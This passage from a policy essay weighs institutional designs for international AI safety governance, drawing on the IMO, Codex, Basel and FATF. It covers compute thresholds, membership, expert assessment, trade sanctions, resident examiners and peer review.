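Duties that do not depend on a particular level of capability would last longer. Governments could require developers to protect their model weights from theft, report serious incidents, admit examiners and name a senior manager responsible for safety. They could also write triggers into the rules, for example by requiring new tests each time the time horizon of a developer's best model doubles. At the current pace, the developer would have to retest every few months, and governments would not need to amend the rule.

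An AI safety treaty could use tacit acceptance to amend the parts that change slowly, while a technical body revises tests and thresholds more often. The EU already leaves revisions of its threshold to its AI Office. States would first have to join the treaty and trust the technical body with real decisions. They would also need national laws that put new thresholds into effect automatically, since many IMO members are slow to write amendments into law.

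The IMO's blocking rule would be risky for AI. If it were based on computing power instead of tonnage, a country with half the world's AI computing power could block every amendment alone. The United States probably has that much. Tacit acceptance also would not overcome the kind of opposition that stalled the Net-Zero Framework.

### Who should belong

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) rates three possible groups of members:

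| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten like-minded countries and the EU** | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| **The United States and China, perhaps with others** | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| **Countries from all regions** | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

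These ratings are judgements. Basel III suggests that a larger group can act quickly in a crisis, but a small group makes sense while only a few countries have frontier developers. A company can't move a large data center as easily as a shipowner can change a ship's flag, but it can rent computing power abroad, so the group would also need to include the countries that host major data centers.

The main danger is that excluded countries will see the group as a cartel. Hatz recalls the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to research in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A group that excluded China and restricted chip sales would raise the same suspicion.

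As a partial remedy, Trager and colleagues suggest that an AI body could reserve board seats for whichever countries are most advanced in AI at the time, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Countries without frontier developers would also need seats, since copied models and cyberattacks can harm them. A small group would lose its main advantage if cheaper training let developers in dozens of countries build dangerous models.

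### Independent experts and industry seats

Codex's separation of risk assessment from risk management should, in principle, transfer to AI. Independent experts could estimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon, and governments could decide how much risk to tolerate. That would at least show whether a dispute was about the evidence or about policy.

However, AI experts can't offer a measure as firm as an acceptable daily intake. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a test can significantly change a model's score. They also quote the British AI safety institute's view that evaluations can't yet certify a model as safe. A good result on a biology exam does not prove that a model could help a beginner build a weapon, and nobody can think of every dangerous ability to test for.

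Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to supply positive evidence of safety before they proceed. JECFA similarly refused to set an acceptable intake for ractopamine until it had better data. But a veterinary drug stays off the market while the experts wait, whereas a developer may already be using its model internally. Expert assessors would need early access to unreleased models and funding that does not depend on developers.

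Limits on industry seats would be harder to apply for AI than at Codex or the IMO, because governments have fewer AI experts of their own. Even the proposals for regulating AI draw on company staff. Ho and colleagues' proposal has co-authors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Trager and colleagues' has two from Microsoft. This does not discredit their ideas, but it shows that the field is small.

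A sensible rule would let company employees give evidence under their company's name but keep them out of national delegations and final decisions. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, goes further by dividing votes equally among environmental, social and economic members. Neither arrangement would help much unless officials understood the evidence, so governments would have to pay enough to attract people who could otherwise work for a developer. They would probably also have to limit how soon those people could work for a developer after leaving government.

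### Goals with a backstop

Goal-based rules suit a technology whose methods change quickly. A rule could require a developer to show that its model will not give a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, and let the developer choose the safeguards. Governments would not have to amend the rule each time someone invented a better safeguard.

Like a bank that uses its own risk models, an AI developer that gains from a low risk estimate has reason to choose tests that produce one. If required safeguards rose automatically with measured capability, as required capital rises with a bank's risk-weighted assets, developers might train or present their models to score just below each threshold for stricter safeguards.

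Regulators could compare results by giving every developer and safety institute the same model to test, as the Basel Committee did when it had banks assess the same borrowers. The British and American institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model in 2024. Repeated tests like this would show how much the testers' results differed, but not whose were right.

An AI equivalent of Basel's output floor could require basic security and outside testing for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Compute is easier to verify than capability because it depends on physical chips. But international proposals put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The rule would work only if regulators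 could verify training runs and lower the threshold often. It would also need to cover small models that developers build from the outputs or weights of larger ones.

### Trade sanctions and inspection by importers

The EU and the United States had power over tankers because they controlled access to their markets, and Trager and colleagues want to use market access in the same way for AI. They cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. Controls on chips are the most promising part of this approach, because chips are physical goods that only one owner can use at a time.

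Bans on products made with uncertified AI models would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can see whether a tanker has a double hull, but a car designed with an uncertified AI model looks the same as any other car. Timber certifiers deal with a similar problem by tracing wood through every company that handles it. Nobody has shown that this would work for AI, which may contribute only a single line of code to a product. A ban only on selling direct access to uncertified models would be easier to enforce.

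A sanction also has to close off markets that its target can't do without. The EU might threaten to exclude a foreign developer from its market, but that developer's government could retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over shipping emissions. Large economies would have to agree on the sanction, or at least not retaliate against the countries that used it.

Port state control offers a way to check foreign AI systems without relying entirely on their home governments. IMO's *Port State Control* quotes Article 218 of the Law of the Sea convention, which lets a port state prosecute a visiting ship for an illegal discharge outside that state's waters. A similar law could let a country penalize a developer that sells a model there but broke safety rules while training it elsewhere.

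An importing country could test a model's answers before allowing its sale. Deeper checks require access to the model's internal workings or its training, which a developer may refuse to give a foreign government. Importing countries could instead inspect the home state's regulator and leave it to check the model, as happens in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards, and it can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator does not. With either approach, importing countries would need skilled testers, shared results and a way to block access. No import check would stop people from running model weights they had already downloaded.

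### Supervision at home and peer review

The regulator in a developer's home country is best placed to inspect the company, because it can work inside without sending secrets abroad. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave six METR staff the kind of access its employees have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic likened them to resident bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

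METR now works inside Anthropic's offices, which makes close supervision of frontier developers look practical. But METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and it lacks the legal powers of government bank examiners, whom banks can't choose. To copy bank supervision in full, governments would have to make access compulsory for every frontier developer and give examiners the power to stop a dangerous project.

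Peer review could then show whether each government was doing its job. Basel's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) would be a poor template in one respect, because its reviewers read only the written rules. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also sends teams to find out whether a country's measures work in practice. Such checks matter more for AI, because a country could copy a good law and have nobody able to test an AI model.

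Researchers already publish simpler grades. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers, in part by whether they have a dedicated body, mandatory internal rules and supporting investment or oversight. Another criterion is whether a country has published, revised or reviewed AI standards since 2024. Outsiders can check these criteria in public documents, but the criteria don't show whether a regulator has ever stopped an unsafe release.

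An RCAP review takes about a year. In that time, AI time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) would grow tenfold at the rate METR reports. An AI body would need to run shorter reviews of the few countries with frontier developers, several times a year. Those countries would have to let foreign reviewers see how their regulators work without exposing developers' secrets. A low grade would also need some consequence, because embarrassment alone has not made the EU or the United States follow the Basel standards in full.

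### Two possible designs

Some of these features fit together better than others. A group of regulators that shares confidential findings would work badly with 180 members, and a sanction on market access needs clear rules that every trading country can read. The table outlines one design based on Basel's methods and another based on the IMO's.

| | Supervisors' club | Treaty body with port-style checks |
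|---|---|---|
| **Members** | AI regulators from countries with frontier developers or large data centers | Any state that joins the treaty |
| **Form of rule** | Minimum standards without legal force | Binding duties with technical annexes |
| **Updates** | By consensus, at any time | Tests by a technical body, the rest by tacit acceptance |
| **Inspection** | Resident examiners from the home regulator | Home state certifies, importing states check |
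| **Pressure to comply** | Frequent peer review with published grades | Loss of sales and access to chips |

A group of national AI regulators modelled on the Basel Committee could start without a treaty. Each regulator would place examiners at the developers it oversees, and every few months all the members would test the same models and compare results. An independent panel would publish its view of the risks. Companies could comment but not attend the meetings where decisions are made. Stricter members could go beyond the common minimum, as Singapore does by requiring its banks to hold more capital than the Basel standards do.

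The club's greatest weakness is that it depends on governments wanting to regulate. On November 19, 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). If the United States joined while holding that position, the consensus rule would let it block any demanding standard. Without the United States, the club would have no authority over many of the leading developers. It could still run joint tests, which need less political agreement, but its members could do little if a test showed that an American model was dangerous.

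The treaty body would depend less on goodwill. If a developer wanted to sell access to a new model in France, French officials would check that the developer's home country had certified the model and could order further tests if they had doubts. A model from a country outside the treaty would have to meet the same standard, following the IMO's principle of no more favourable treatment. Countries would share their findings, so a small state would not have to repeat every test.

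The worst harm from an AI model could happen before it reaches any border. A developer may use a new model for its own research for months before selling it, and a thief could copy it during that time. A model that never leaves its developer's servers would be out of foreign inspectors' reach, like the tankers of the shadow fleet. Chip controls apply earlier, but importing states can't use them against a country that already has the chips.
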